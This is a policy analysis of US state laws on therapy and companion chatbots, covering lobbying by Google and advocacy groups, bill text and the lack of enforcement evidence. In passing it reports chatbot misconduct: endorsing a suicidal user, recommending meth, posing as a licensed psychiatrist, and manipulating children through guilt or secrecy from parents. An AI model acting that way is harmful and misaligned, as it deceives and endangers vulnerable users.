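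A state may be able to use a law it already has. Manatt reports that Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI in May 2026 under the state's Medical Practice Act, after a chatbot allegedly posed as a psychiatrist with a made-up licence number. Brennen finds that states controlled by either party are passing laws on AI in mental health and professional licensing, as they are with companion laws.

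The drawback is that much of the burden falls on clinicians. Aldhalimi cites a survey of 1,742 psychologists in which 56% had used AI to assist their practice at least once in the previous year. Many clinicians have little say over the software their hospital installs, and the boards that would discipline them may lack the technical knowledge to judge whether they broke the rules. In Illinois, a psychologist also faces limits that a psychiatrist treating the same patient does not, because the act exempts physicians.

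### Professional associations

Social workers campaigned for both 2025 bans. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers says in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it "led the charge" for AB 406. The Illinois chapter backed HB 1806 and, Pluribus reported, warned its members that without action "the integrity of our profession will be at risk". Social workers know what can go wrong in therapy, but they have an interest in keeping out a cheap competitor. The two chapters may have shared the idea of a ban, but the laws differ too much to have come from a common draft.

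An opinion article in the Sun Journal says that Kuhn's bill in Maine was "drafted in partnership with Spurwink and others". Spurwink is a nonprofit that offers mental health services in the state. Licensing boards can also spread information. A paper by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board summarizes the Nevada and Utah laws and sets out the text of an act.

By contrast, Vaile Wright, the American Psychological Association's senior director of health care innovation, told Pluribus that "we don't support an all-out ban" and called Utah's law a positive step. The association thinks that chatbots based on psychological research and tested by clinicians could ease the shortage of therapists. Despite the association's support, no other state adopted Utah's design in 2026.

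### The evidence legislators had

Legislators mostly relied on examples of chatbots giving dangerous answers. Utah's presentation included a chatbot that praised a researcher for looking after her health when she said she wanted to jump off a cliff. Southern Illinois Now's report on Illinois's new law mentioned a therapy chatbot that had recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. It also described a 2024 hearing at which experts warned legislators against treating AI as a cheaper alternative to medical expertise. Representative Barbara Hernandez compared therapy chatbots to someone who only pretends to have medical training (Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025)).

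At Maine's hearing in February 2026, Kuhn cited a paper in which researchers told a therapy chatbot that they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. The chatbot listed the heights. This is a serious failure, and test prompts like this one are a good way to find such failures. But they can't show how often chatbots fail this way in ordinary use, or whether users do better or worse than people who get no help.

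The more favourable evidence was about chatbots built for therapy. Pluribus described a clinical trial of one called Therabot. The researchers saw promise for effective treatment at scale but wanted more research. *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054* similarly says that some early-stage systems can detect symptoms and draft evidence-based treatment plans, while general models with simple prompts have limited diagnostic accuracy and handle cultural and emotional topics less well.

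Kuhn didn't mention Therabot and told the committee that a safe, high-quality app "does not exist today". She may have been right, since a chatbot in a trial is not the same as an app on sale. Still, the bill's sponsor told the committee about only the unfavourable research.

Surveys are better evidence that people want mental health advice from chatbots than that the advice helps them. In one survey that Aldhalimi cites, 13% of 1,058 adolescents and young adults had asked generative AI for mental health advice, and 93% of those users found it helpful. But people can find advice helpful without getting better, and a survey like this would miss the people a chatbot had harmed most severely.

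Maine's legislators could also have asked how the earlier laws were working. By the hearing, Nevada's ban had been in force for seven and a half months and Illinois's for six and a half. Kuhn said both states and Utah had laws "similar to what is proposed here", but she reported no effects from any of them. Utah's law differs because it allows the apps that Maine's bill would ban. Maine edited Illinois's text with some care, but on this evidence it was imitating Illinois.

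### Protection from bad care or loss of help

Supporters of a ban argue that a licence guarantees training and gives clients someone to hold responsible. If anything may provide therapy, Kuhn asked, "why do we license professionals at all?" Opponents reply that a ban can also do harm. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that Nevada may be prematurely denying its residents a safe and effective treatment. About 40% of adolescents who need mental health care receive none, according to Aldhalimi.

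Kuhn acknowledged that some people use therapy apps because they can't find or afford a therapist, or because theirs isn't available at night. She thought someone in crisis would do better to call the 988 line. That is good advice for an emergency, but it does little for a person who needs months of treatment and is on a waiting list.

The effect of a ban depends largely on what people do when they can't get a therapy app. If they see a therapist instead, the ban probably protects them. If they get no care, it is much less clear that the ban helps. They might also turn to a general assistant, which the bans hardly restrict. The law would then have moved them from a product designed for therapy to one that wasn't, and early research gives some reason to think that would be worse. Nobody seems to have studied what users in Nevada and Illinois turned to.

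Utah's approach avoids this problem but requires a great deal of trust in companies. Suppliers do their own testing, and Aldhalimi points out that the law doesn't define meaningful clinician involvement, so a company could qualify for the defence with very little of it. The users at risk include children and people with serious mental illness.

States could compromise by exempting well-tested products from a ban. Illinois has no such exemption, so its law treats a medical device reviewed by the Food and Drug Administration like any other app. Maine's bill exempted approved research and tools that federal health programs authorize or pay for. Colorado exempted products cleared by the Food and Drug Administration for behavioural health, but only if they do "not diagnose or treat mental health disorders". A chatbot whose maker had shown regulators that it treats depression would therefore not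 qualify.

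## Bills drafted by companies and advocacy groups

Professional associations campaigned for the therapy bans. For companion chatbots, technology companies and child-safety groups have offered more bill text than any other outside groups. NPR reported in September 2026 that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country, which might explain the near-identical bills in Nebraska and Idaho.

### How an outside draft becomes law

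Only legislators can introduce bills, so a group with a draft has to find a sponsor. The printed bill carries the sponsor's name, usually without identifying the author. The group can also ask for changes at committee hearings, or persuade legislators to attach its text to another bill that is closer to passing.

The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) that legislators relied more on ALEC's model bills when they had little time and staff of their own and when they already shared the group's pro-business views. Child safety appeals to both parties, so sponsors may be easier to find for a chatbot draft than for most business bills.

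Nebraska's LB 1185 went through most of these steps. At its hearing on 9 February 2026, Senator Brad von Gillern had just received a letter from TechNet, a trade group of technology companies. He asked the sponsor, Eliot Bostar, whether TechNet had brought him the bill. Bostar replied that it had started with his own interest in the subject and that he had then worked with the industry on the wording. He didn't say whether anyone had given him a draft (Nebraska Legislature, *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee February 9, 2026*, 2026).

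Tim Hruza, who testified for Google, thanked Bostar for their conversations since the bill was introduced. He praised the bill's limits on sexual content and unpredictable rewards, its required disclosures and its tools for parents. Tech Nebraska, a state technology association, and the Greater Omaha Chamber also supported the bill, and both singled out its ban on private suits for praise. Nobody at the hearing registered as an opponent, but Sean Owings, a private citizen who called himself neutral, criticized the bill's cost and its exemption for internal business tools.

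The committee then amended the bill to exempt customer service chatbots, as Tech Nebraska had suggested, and to make enforcement by the attorney general optional rather than mandatory, according to the Nebraska Legislature's committee statement.

By mid-March LB 1185 had stalled. On 24 March the committee's chair, Mike Jacobson, used an amendment to add its provisions to LB 525, his bill on farm data. Senators adopted the amendment 34 to 0, as reported in the Nebraska Legislature's *Ag privacy bill amended to include AI protections, advanced*. LB 525 passed on 10 April. The chatbot text never had a final vote of its own, so a senator who disliked it would have had to oppose a farm bill the governor had requested. Still, LB 1185 had already received a public hearing, and Senator Tanya Storer, who had sponsored a rival bill, spoke in its favour. Apart from the committee's changes, LB 525 repeats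 the chatbot provisions of LB 1185 almost word for word.

### Google's edits in Hawaii

Hawaii's record is more revealing because Google submitted its edits in writing. On 10 February, the day after the Nebraska hearing, Nahelani Parsons testified for Google in support of SB 3001 and attached a list of amendments. Her reasons and wording were largely the same as Hruza's. Her statement is in a bundle that begins with the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026).

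The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026) records that two Senate committees accepted several of the requests. The table traces four of them to the law Governor Josh Green signed on 14 July.

| Google's request | Senate committees | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders every three hours instead of hourly | Every three hours | Hourly for minors |
| Leave out chatbots integrated into other platforms | Narrowed the definition | New definition, without that exemption |
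| Delete a clause that Google read as allowing private suits | Made violations unfair or deceptive practices | Kept the committees' rule |
| Allow a year before the law applies | 1 July 2027 | In force on signing |

The committees also agreed with Google that a duty to keep chatbots from producing suicide content was "duplicative". They said they wanted to bring the bill in line with other states' laws.

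One of the largest cuts to Hawaii's bill came from the state's attorney general. The bill had contained much the same list as Nebraska's of things a chatbot must not say to minors, including statements that simulate emotional dependence. Google praised the bill in testimony for limiting romantic or sentient personas. The attorney general recommended deleting the list as vague and open to challenge on free speech grounds, and the committees did so. In March the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, complained that the bill let chatbots create emotional bonds and claim sentience, and said it protected "Big Tech". The gap was real, but it resulted from the attorney general's advice rather than industry lobbying.

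Google asked for two more changes on 4 March, in testimony collected with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). The first was to a sentence that protects the developer of an AI model when another company's chatbot breaks the law. Google wanted the sentence to refer to a "conversational" AI system that a third party had "made available to the public", instead of one that the third party had "developed".

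Nebraska's bill has nearly the same sentence, and its committee also inserted "conversational" there. The committee also redefined an operator as someone who makes a service available to the public, dropping the requirement that the operator develop it. Such similar edits to an obscure sentence, made within weeks of each other in two distant states, suggest that someone was maintaining a common text. Google is the obvious candidate because it lobbied for both bills. The edits don't show who wrote the first version.

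The protection for developers matters to smaller companies. Aidgentic, which builds applications on other companies' models, opposed Hawaii's bill, arguing that only a model's developer can fix its underlying flaws. It said that making Aidgentic liable would be like blaming a website builder for a fault in the browser. Google both develops models and runs chatbots, so the sentence protects part of its business while leaving the risk with operators like Aidgentic.

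The bill barred operators from using minors' personal data for targeted advertising. Google's other request was to define targeted advertising so that it excluded ads based on what users do on an operator's own websites. Under that definition, a company with many popular services could have kept using a child's activity on all of them to choose ads.

In April, negotiators from the two chambers rewrote the bill, replacing "conversational artificial intelligence services" with "AI companion" (Hawaii State Legislature, *Conference Committee Rep*, 2026). The new definition, like New York's, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. Tobey and colleagues found that Hawaii's law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business chatbots or other narrow uses.

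The negotiators didn't explain these changes, and not everything they did favored Google's critics. They also removed a duty to prevent certain representations and manipulative engagement techniques, the kind of rule the Young People's Alliance had asked for. They instead barred operators from letting a companion discourage a minor from ending a conversation.

### Three clauses in six bills

In March, Transformer compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with Oregon's law and identified three differences. All the bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. The bills also limited who could sue, in the strictest cases to the attorney general alone, and narrowly defined when an operator had to treat a user as a child. Google had publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's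 questions about the company's role in drafting the text.

Arizona's governor vetoed the bill there. The other five became law, some after substantial changes. The table compares Nebraska's and Hawaii's laws with three that came from other bills.

| Law | Feature of another service | Enforcement | When the duties toward minors apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | No general exemption | Attorney general | No separate duties |
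| California, SB 243 | No general exemption | Private suits | The operator knows the user is a minor |
| Washington | No general exemption | Private suits allowed | The user is a known minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors |
| Nebraska | Exempt | Attorney general only | The operator has actual knowledge or reasonable certainty |
| Hawaii | No general exemption | General consumer protection law | The operator has actual knowledge or reasonable certainty |

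Two of the three clauses are therefore poor evidence of an industry draft, because New York already relied on its attorney general and California's knowledge standard is, if anything, narrower than Nebraska's. The carve-out for features is more distinctive, but Georgia's bill lacked it in March. Georgia and Colorado also ended up requiring operators to estimate users' ages, which is hard to reconcile with a draft meant to spare companies from learning them.

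#### The carve-out for features

Nebraska's LB 525 exempts any feature built into another app, website or program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". Google defended a similar limit in Hawaii by noting that Google Maps uses generative AI to help people discover places and that its Gemini chatbot can summarize a document in Google Docs. Few people would want a law to require a suicide protocol for a map search.

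The critics' examples are harder to dismiss. The Young People's Alliance pointed to My AI, which Snapchat pins to the top of teenagers' chat lists and which remembers earlier conversations. Snapchat is a messaging app, so its owner could argue that My AI is only a feature of it. Meta could say the same of its chatbot inside Instagram. Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, a Seattle nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, told Hawaii's legislators that Gemini would be exempt too, but the exemption wouldn't cover Gemini's stand-alone app.

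A court could read "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service" as describing the feature and not the program around it, in which case My AI would lose the exemption. But the clause would then exempt only things the law doesn't cover anyway, and courts usually avoid readings that give a clause no effect.

Google's examples didn't require such a broad exemption. Nebraska separately exempts programs designed for "a narrow and discrete topic", which would probably cover a place finder. A tool that summarizes documents may not "primarily" simulate conversation, and so may not need an exemption. Legislators could have exempted embedded tools by function. The exemption instead depends on where a tool appears, so it also covers the social media companies, whose chatbots reach large numbers of teenagers.

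#### Enforcement by the attorney general alone

Tech Nebraska argued that private suits are costly and unpredictable and could drive start-ups away. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, also warns of statutory damages and potential class actions.

Jaisimha objects that an attorney general may not have the staff or the money. Hawaii's consumer protection office gave this some support when it asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, a lawyer and an investigator. Nebraska's law makes the problem worse in two ways. The attorney general "may" enforce it but doesn't have to, and nobody else can sue if the office does nothing. Civil penalties start at $1,000 per violation but stop at $500,000 per operator, so a company could reach the limit after 500 violations and pay no penalties for the rest. The attorney general can, however, also recover actual damages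 for people the operator has harmed.

Google asked Hawaii's committees to delete an enforcement clause because it "constitutes a Private Right of Action". The committees instead made clear that violations count as unfair or deceptive practices, and the final law keeps that rule. Hawaii's consumer law generally lets injured people sue over such practices, so the chatbot law may still allow the private lawsuits Google opposed.

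#### What an operator has to know

Suppose a user who hasn't given her age mentions eighth-grade homework, and the operator's software estimates a 70% chance that she is a minor. The operator could plausibly say that it had neither actual knowledge nor reasonable certainty of her age. The Young People's Alliance wanted the duties to apply whenever an operator "should reasonably know" that a user is a minor, which would make such signs much harder to ignore.

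Most of Nebraska's protections cover only minors with an account, so its rules on sexual content and emotional dependence don't protect a child who uses a chatbot as a guest. Google had told Hawaii's committees that covering guests was unworkable because operators could meet the bill's requirements only for logged-in users. That argument is convincing for parental controls, which require an account, but not for a notice or a crisis referral, which an operator can show to anyone.

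The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, raised the opposite objection to Hawaii's standard. It feared that even "reasonable certainty" could push companies to verify ages or collect more data about users' behavior. Any standard stricter than actual knowledge creates some of this pressure. The dispute is about how much privacy all users should give up so that operators can identify which users are children.

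### The narrowing of California's SB 243

Industry helped reshape SB 243 before other states borrowed from it. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that several trade groups first opposed both SB 243 and a stricter bill, AB 1064. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering AI companions to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm. After legislators weakened SB 243, some of the groups backed it as the alternative to AB 1064.

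Legislators removed independent audits, added exemptions for video games and smart speakers, and postponed some requirements. Two people briefed on the talks said Governor Newsom's office had been consulted on the late amendments. Industry was therefore only one influence on the text, since a sponsor who expects a veto also has reason to compromise with the governor.

The bill lost much of its original support because of the changes. The Tech Oversight Project, Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew days before the final votes, and Mothers Against Media Addiction also dropped out. The paediatricians warned that parents might believe the law protected their children when it didn't, and that it could "establish a harmful precedent for other states".

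According to Lima-Strong's review of state filings, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, reported $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups, reported $40,000. Common Sense reported just over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. Together, the four industry groups spent about five times as much as the two advocacy groups.

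These totals also cover many other bills, and they end in June, probably before lobbying on the two chatbot bills peaked, so they can't show how much anyone spent to change SB 243. The American Innovators Network also spent over $50,000 on more than 90 online ads about California politics. Over two dozen of the ads attacked AB 1064, with the message that it would "hurt classrooms".

The industry was divided over the result. The head of the Chamber of Progress called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable", while TechNet still had concerns. The American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both bills, partly because small companies would struggle with the private suits that SB 243 allows. Jaisimha later told Hawaii's legislators that "tech was neutral" on private suits in California, Oregon and Washington, but for California that leaves out the network's letters.

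Steve Padilla, the senator who wrote SB 243, said he would have liked the strongest possible protections but needed votes in the legislature and the governor's signature to get any. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, so Padilla judged correctly what could become law that year.

The paediatricians' fear about other states came only partly true. Nebraska adopted California's narrow rule on sexual statements to minors, but it also revived the ban on unpredictable rewards that California had dropped. Google gave that ban as one of its reasons for supporting Nebraska's bill, which was stricter in this respect than California's compromise.

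### Drafts from advocacy groups

Advocacy groups also write bills, usually more openly. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), promoted by the privacy organization and its allies, treats chatbots as products. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails, and cites more than 70 endorsing organizations. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has its own model bill and offers to help any state legislator who wants to introduce it, according to Lassen News' *Public Citizen unveils new tracker for state legislation regulating chatbots*.

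Immediately after LB 1185, Nebraska's committee heard LB 1083, which Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a small nonprofit, said he had worked with Storer and another senator to develop. The bill would have required the largest AI developers and chatbot providers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the attorney general, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. Industry helped edit this bill too. After banks and other businesses raised concerns, Storer brought an amendment exempting customer service chatbots.

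Nebraska's LB 1083 let companies choose their own safeguards and held them to their promises, while LB 1185 prescribed particular safeguards for minors. CCIA (2026) called LB 1083 "expansive and fragmented" and contrasted it with the "clear disclosures" in LB 1185. The Nebraska Legislature reported that the attorney general's office testified for LB 1083. Legislators attached only LB 1185 to the farm-data bill, however, and the office became the sole enforcer of LB 1185.

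Advocates can also copy text from one state's law into proposals for another. In the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 HD1 Testimony CPC 03 24 26* (2026), the Young People's Alliance offered legislators either a section from another Hawaii bill, HB 1782, or Washington's list of manipulative techniques, which it copied in full. The rule on discouraging minors from leaving in Hawaii's final law resembles one item in that list, though the negotiators could have found the idea elsewhere.

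Jaisimha said the Transparency Coalition had worked with legislators in several states, including California and New York, but his testimony does not show whether the coalition wrote any of those states' provisions. He asked Hawaii to remove the carve-out for features and to allow private suits, as the three West Coast states do.

AB 1064 may have had the clearest influence on a later law. Connecticut's ban on offering minors companions that are foreseeably capable of harm resembles the test that Common Sense and other groups had supported in California. But the two share only an idea and a few words, and foreseeability is a standard concept in liability law, so Connecticut's drafters may have arrived at it independently.

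The twelve companion laws show no comparable sign of the People-First bill. Its updated text dates from January 2026, when many legislatures were already working on their own bills. At least five Oregon groups endorsed the People-First bill, and Oregon's law allows private suits, but California's law already did.

Comparing texts is biased toward finding advocates' influence, because anyone can check a published model bill against a statute. But a draft that a lobbyist emails to a sponsor may become public only if someone releases the email.

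### Capture or ordinary lobbying

Critics describe the bills Google supports as capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself at the public's expense. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that technology lobbyists supply the full text of bills and then use proxy groups to create the appearance of local support. Sam Hiner, who directs the Young People's Alliance, feared that legislators would think they had solved the problem while minors remained unprotected.

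Some of the evidence for coordination is circular. The Young People's Alliance told Hawaii's legislators that similar bills in six states had apparently been coordinated, but it was repeating the conclusion of a Transformer article, which it linked to and which quotes Hiner. The group's statement and the article should count as one source. The parallel edits in Nebraska and Hawaii are stronger evidence because they come from legislative records.

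Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress gave a more innocent explanation. He said he hadn't seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with legislators. This could produce similar bills without a model bill. Google would still have much the same influence, since several states would be adopting one company's preferences.

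Some people outside the industry also defend expert drafting. Doris told Nebraska's committee that governments are not always the best place to write highly technical requirements and that much of the expertise is inside the companies, and the chair agreed. But whether a teenager's chatbot should be exempt because it is inside Instagram is mostly a question about whom the law should protect, and knowing how the product works gives a company's engineers no special authority on that.

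Google argued for common text by saying that hourly reminders would add to an "unworkable patchwork". Google was right that California and New York both used three hours, though California did so only for minors. Jaisimha also appealed to consistency when he asked why Hawaii's residents should have weaker rights to sue than people in California, Oregon and Washington. Each side wanted Hawaii to match other states on the provisions it liked. Uniformity is a good reason to prefer a common reminder interval, because the exact number may matter little, but it is a weaker reason to copy an exemption.

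Opposition from trade groups also complicates the charge of capture. CCIA opposed Hawaii's bill in April, and NetChoice (2026), another industry association, objected to its "sweeping data privacy mandates" and vague standards. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* (2026), a House committee report, lists both Google and the Transparency Coalition as supporters. By then, however, the bill contained data rules that weren't in its first version, and TechNet's complaint was mainly about those additions. The trade groups' opposition shows that the industry didn't control the bill, but it is weak evidence about whether the original clauses favoured Google.

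The case for capture is strongest in Nebraska, where the carve-out and the ban on private suits stayed in the final law and the amendments only made enforcement optional, widened the exemptions or tidied the wording. Even there, the case depends on what legislators would have passed otherwise. LB 1083 was available and had the attorney general's support, but it didn't prohibit sexual or romantic content for minors. If the alternative was no law, Google's support may have helped Nebraska's children get some protection, though on terms that suited Google.

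Neither side gave Hawaii's legislators evidence about how an existing chatbot law had worked. Google cited California's and New York's reminder interval without claiming that it helped anyone. Jaisimha cited OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million users, or 0.15%, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That estimate is a strong reason to want a crisis protocol, but it doesn't measure whether the protocols that two states already required were reaching those users.

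## Whether states learned from enforcement

Hawaii's legislators heard no evidence about how an existing chatbot law had worked, and very little existed in early 2026. States can learn from another state's law only after it produces results they can observe, such as a court ruling, a penalty or a count of users referred to help. New York's and California's first companion laws had barely had time to produce such results when most other legislatures voted.

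### How long the first laws had been in force

| New law | Became law | New York's first law in force for | California's SB 243 in force for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | Not yet in force | – |
| Washington and Oregon | March 2026 | About 4 months | Under 3 months |
| Idaho | Around 1 April | Almost 5 months | 3 months |
| Nebraska | 14 April | 5 months | 3½ months |
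| Georgia and Iowa | By May | Under 7 months | Under 5 months |
| Connecticut and Colorado | 27 and 29 May | Almost 7 months | Almost 5 months |
| Rhode Island | By June | Under 8 months | Under 6 months |
| Hawaii | 14 July | 8 months | 6½ months |
| California's second set | 10 September | 10 months | 8 months |
| New York's second law | 28 October | Almost 12 months | Almost 10 months |

Colorado's enactment date comes from the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 July, probably by mistake, since MultiState already counted the law as enacted in June.

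Legislators had even less evidence when they wrote the bills. Washington's first draft became public on 31 December 2025, the day before California's law took effect. Nebraska's text dates from 21 January and Oregon's from 2 February, and Colorado's bill, HB 26-1263, was before the legislature by 19 February, according to Digital Policy Alert. New York's legislature passed its second law months before Hochul signed it, so the signing date makes the law look better informed than it was. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) puts final passage in June.

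California's operators file their first reports on crisis referrals in July 2027, eight months after the last of these laws was signed, so no legislature that has passed a companion law so far could have read one before voting.

Healthier Colorado, the advocacy group that led the campaign for Colorado's law, nevertheless said that it had used "the best available data and lessons learned from other states" (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*). The group didn't say in its statement what those lessons were. They are very unlikely to have been about the results of other states' laws, but they could have been about drafting, such as the gap in California's law that Colorado closed by requiring age estimation.

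Colorado took some of its wording from its own existing laws. Parents objected that operators need only take "technically feasible" or "reasonable" measures to protect minors, which they thought let companies decide what was feasible. The sponsors answered that the language mirrored duties the law already placed on landlords and on companies that hold consumers' data.

### The missing cases

As of early December 2026, no suit or penalty under New York's or California's first companion law seems to have made the news. There may be some that went unreported, because a family can file in a county court without attracting attention and an attorney general can settle with a company before suing. But legislators in other states can't learn from cases they haven't heard of.

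The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) lists eight incidents in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence. None of them could show whether SB 243, the state's existing chatbot law, worked, because seven took place before it came into force and the eighth was a shooting in Canada. The analysis is a useful check because staff wrote it for a 1 July hearing on a bill to strengthen the state's chatbot rules, so they had good reason to look for cases that tested the existing law.

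The mental health laws seem to have produced no publicized penalties either. Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI's developer relied on an older law about medical practice.

The lack of cases may mean that operators are complying, or that they are breaking the law without anyone noticing. Under SB 243, people can sue only if a violation injured them, and they can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A teenager who never saw a three-hour reminder probably doesn't know that the law required one, and would struggle to show that its absence harmed her. Violations of the crisis protocol are more likely to reach court, but only after serious harm has occurred.

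### Lawsuits under older laws

States could also have learned from cases brought under consumer protection, privacy and product liability law. There are more of these cases, and some are older than any companion statute. A complaint alleges a harm and describes how the chatbot behaved, but legislators can't tell whether existing law could deal with the harm until they see the outcome.

| Event | Date | Main decisions still to come | Sign of an effect on bill text |
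|---|---|---|---|
| 42 attorneys general write to AI companies | December 2025 | Ten states' first laws | A California committee compared its bill with the letter |
| Kentucky sues Character.AI | January 2026 | Ten states' first laws | None known |
| Character.AI and Google settle with families | January 2026 | Ten states' first laws | None known |
| Florida investigates OpenAI, then sues | April and June 2026 | California's September laws | The same committee cited the investigation |
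| Eight states sue OpenAI | October 2026 | Hochul's signature | None known |
| Attorneys general intervene in Character.AI's bankruptcy | October and November 2026 | Hochul's signature, then bills for 2027 | None known |

Kentucky was the first state to sue Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleged that the app exposed children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse, and he relied on data privacy law and the state's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. No later bill appears to take its wording from his complaint.

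Legislators could have drawn opposite lessons from the Kentucky suit. If Coleman wins, older laws may be enough and a state could leave chatbots to its attorney general, but a loss would strengthen the case for a specific statute. Joanna Forster, a lawyer who advises companies, told Bloomberg Government that she expected the 2026 bills to let plaintiffs sue under chatbot law itself instead of relying on general legal theories. Many of the bills did, but New York and California had already done so in 2025, before Kentucky sued.

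The January settlements ended the best-known family cases before a jury could decide whether a chatbot had caused a death, so legislators got no finding about which feature was at fault. A verdict that blamed a character's romantic role-play, for example, would have given them a reason to ban that feature first.

#### The attorneys general's letter

The letter that 42 attorneys general sent to 13 companies in December 2025 is more likely than any lawsuit to have influenced bill text. It went to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI's developer, and gave examples of what parents had reported. In one, a chatbot claimed to be a real human who felt abandoned, to make a child spend more time with it. In others, chatbots told children to hide a romantic relationship from their parents.

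Washington's first draft appeared about three weeks later. It barred chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a child wants to leave, and legislators later added a ban on encouraging secrecy toward parents. These provisions closely match the letter in substance, but families had already made similar allegations in court. A Texas family said Character.AI's chatbots had turned their son against them, and Juliana's family said the chatbots had encouraged her isolation. Washington's drafters could have started from the letter, the complaints or press reports about either.

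In California, the link is documented. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced the letter's 16 requests and marked those that SB 1119 would address. The attorneys general had asked companies to accept independent audits and log incidents publicly, and the bill provided for annual audits and a public channel for reporting incidents.

The audits still can't have originated with the letter, because SB 243 had included them in 2025 until legislators removed them. The committee also traced the new bill's framework to a ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had proposed and then dropped. The attorneys general probably made existing ideas easier to defend.

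#### Florida and the suits against OpenAI

Florida began investigating OpenAI in April 2026. A man suspected of a mass shooting at Florida State University had exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT before and during the attack, some about firearms and the busiest times at the student union. Tech Policy Press reported that the state sued in June.

The California committee cited the investigation as an example of harm to others, and SB 1119 would require measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt someone. But AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, had already covered encouragement of violence. The shooting case gave California another reason for the rule but didn't change its basic content.

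Eight states sued OpenAI in October, too late to influence any of the twelve states' first laws. The suits came two weeks before Hochul signed New York's second bill and may have made signing it more attractive in an election year, but the bill's text had been settled since June.

#### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Several states had been investigating Character.AI since the Setzer suit in 2024 and had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. When the company went into bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). By late November the group had grown to 42 and opposed the sale outright. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*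 (2026) says the company planned a 1 December auction of the private chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors.

Ten of the 40 attorneys general who signed the October notice came from states with a companion law. Iowa and Nebraska were the only states with such a law whose attorneys general did not sign. The other 30 signers came from states without one or from the District of Columbia. Attorneys general therefore share information about chatbots well beyond the states that have legislated. They also often advise legislators on enforcement, so this network is a likely route for any evidence from cases that reaches bill drafters.

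The bankruptcy also exposed a problem that has little to do with reminders or crisis protocols. Users had told Character.AI about their mental health and relationships, and creditors could now sell those conversations. A 2027 bill that protects chat histories when an operator fails could plausibly be a case of learning from enforcement. It would still need to be compared with SB 1119, which by June 2026 already proposed to ban the sale of children's personal information and require their conversations to be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to keep them.

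### What companies changed

Lawmakers also had evidence from the companies' own products. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes that companies had made after lawsuits and public criticism. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18. OpenAI promised to let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts and to alert parents when its system detected that a teenager was in acute distress. Meta introduced parental controls with daily time limits, and Bloomberg Government reported in February 2026 that Meta had since barred minors from its chatbots.

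Such changes are good evidence that a safeguard is possible. After OpenAI announced alerts for parents, the industry could no longer easily argue that they were impossible to build. SB 1119 then proposed to require such alerts within 12 hours of a serious risk. It also proposed limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day for children, after Meta had introduced its own time limits. The committee's list shows that legislators knew about these products, but it doesn't show that they took the bill's requirements from them.

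It is much less clear whether the safeguards help. Character.AI's ban on minors was the closest thing to a trial of Connecticut's approach, and it began about six months before Connecticut's governor signed the law. The company could have told legislators how many minors left, how many came back with a false birth date, and perhaps where the rest went. If most of them moved to a service with weaker safeguards, a ban on one product might have done more harm than good. That information would have been more useful to Connecticut than anything New York's statute had produced by then.

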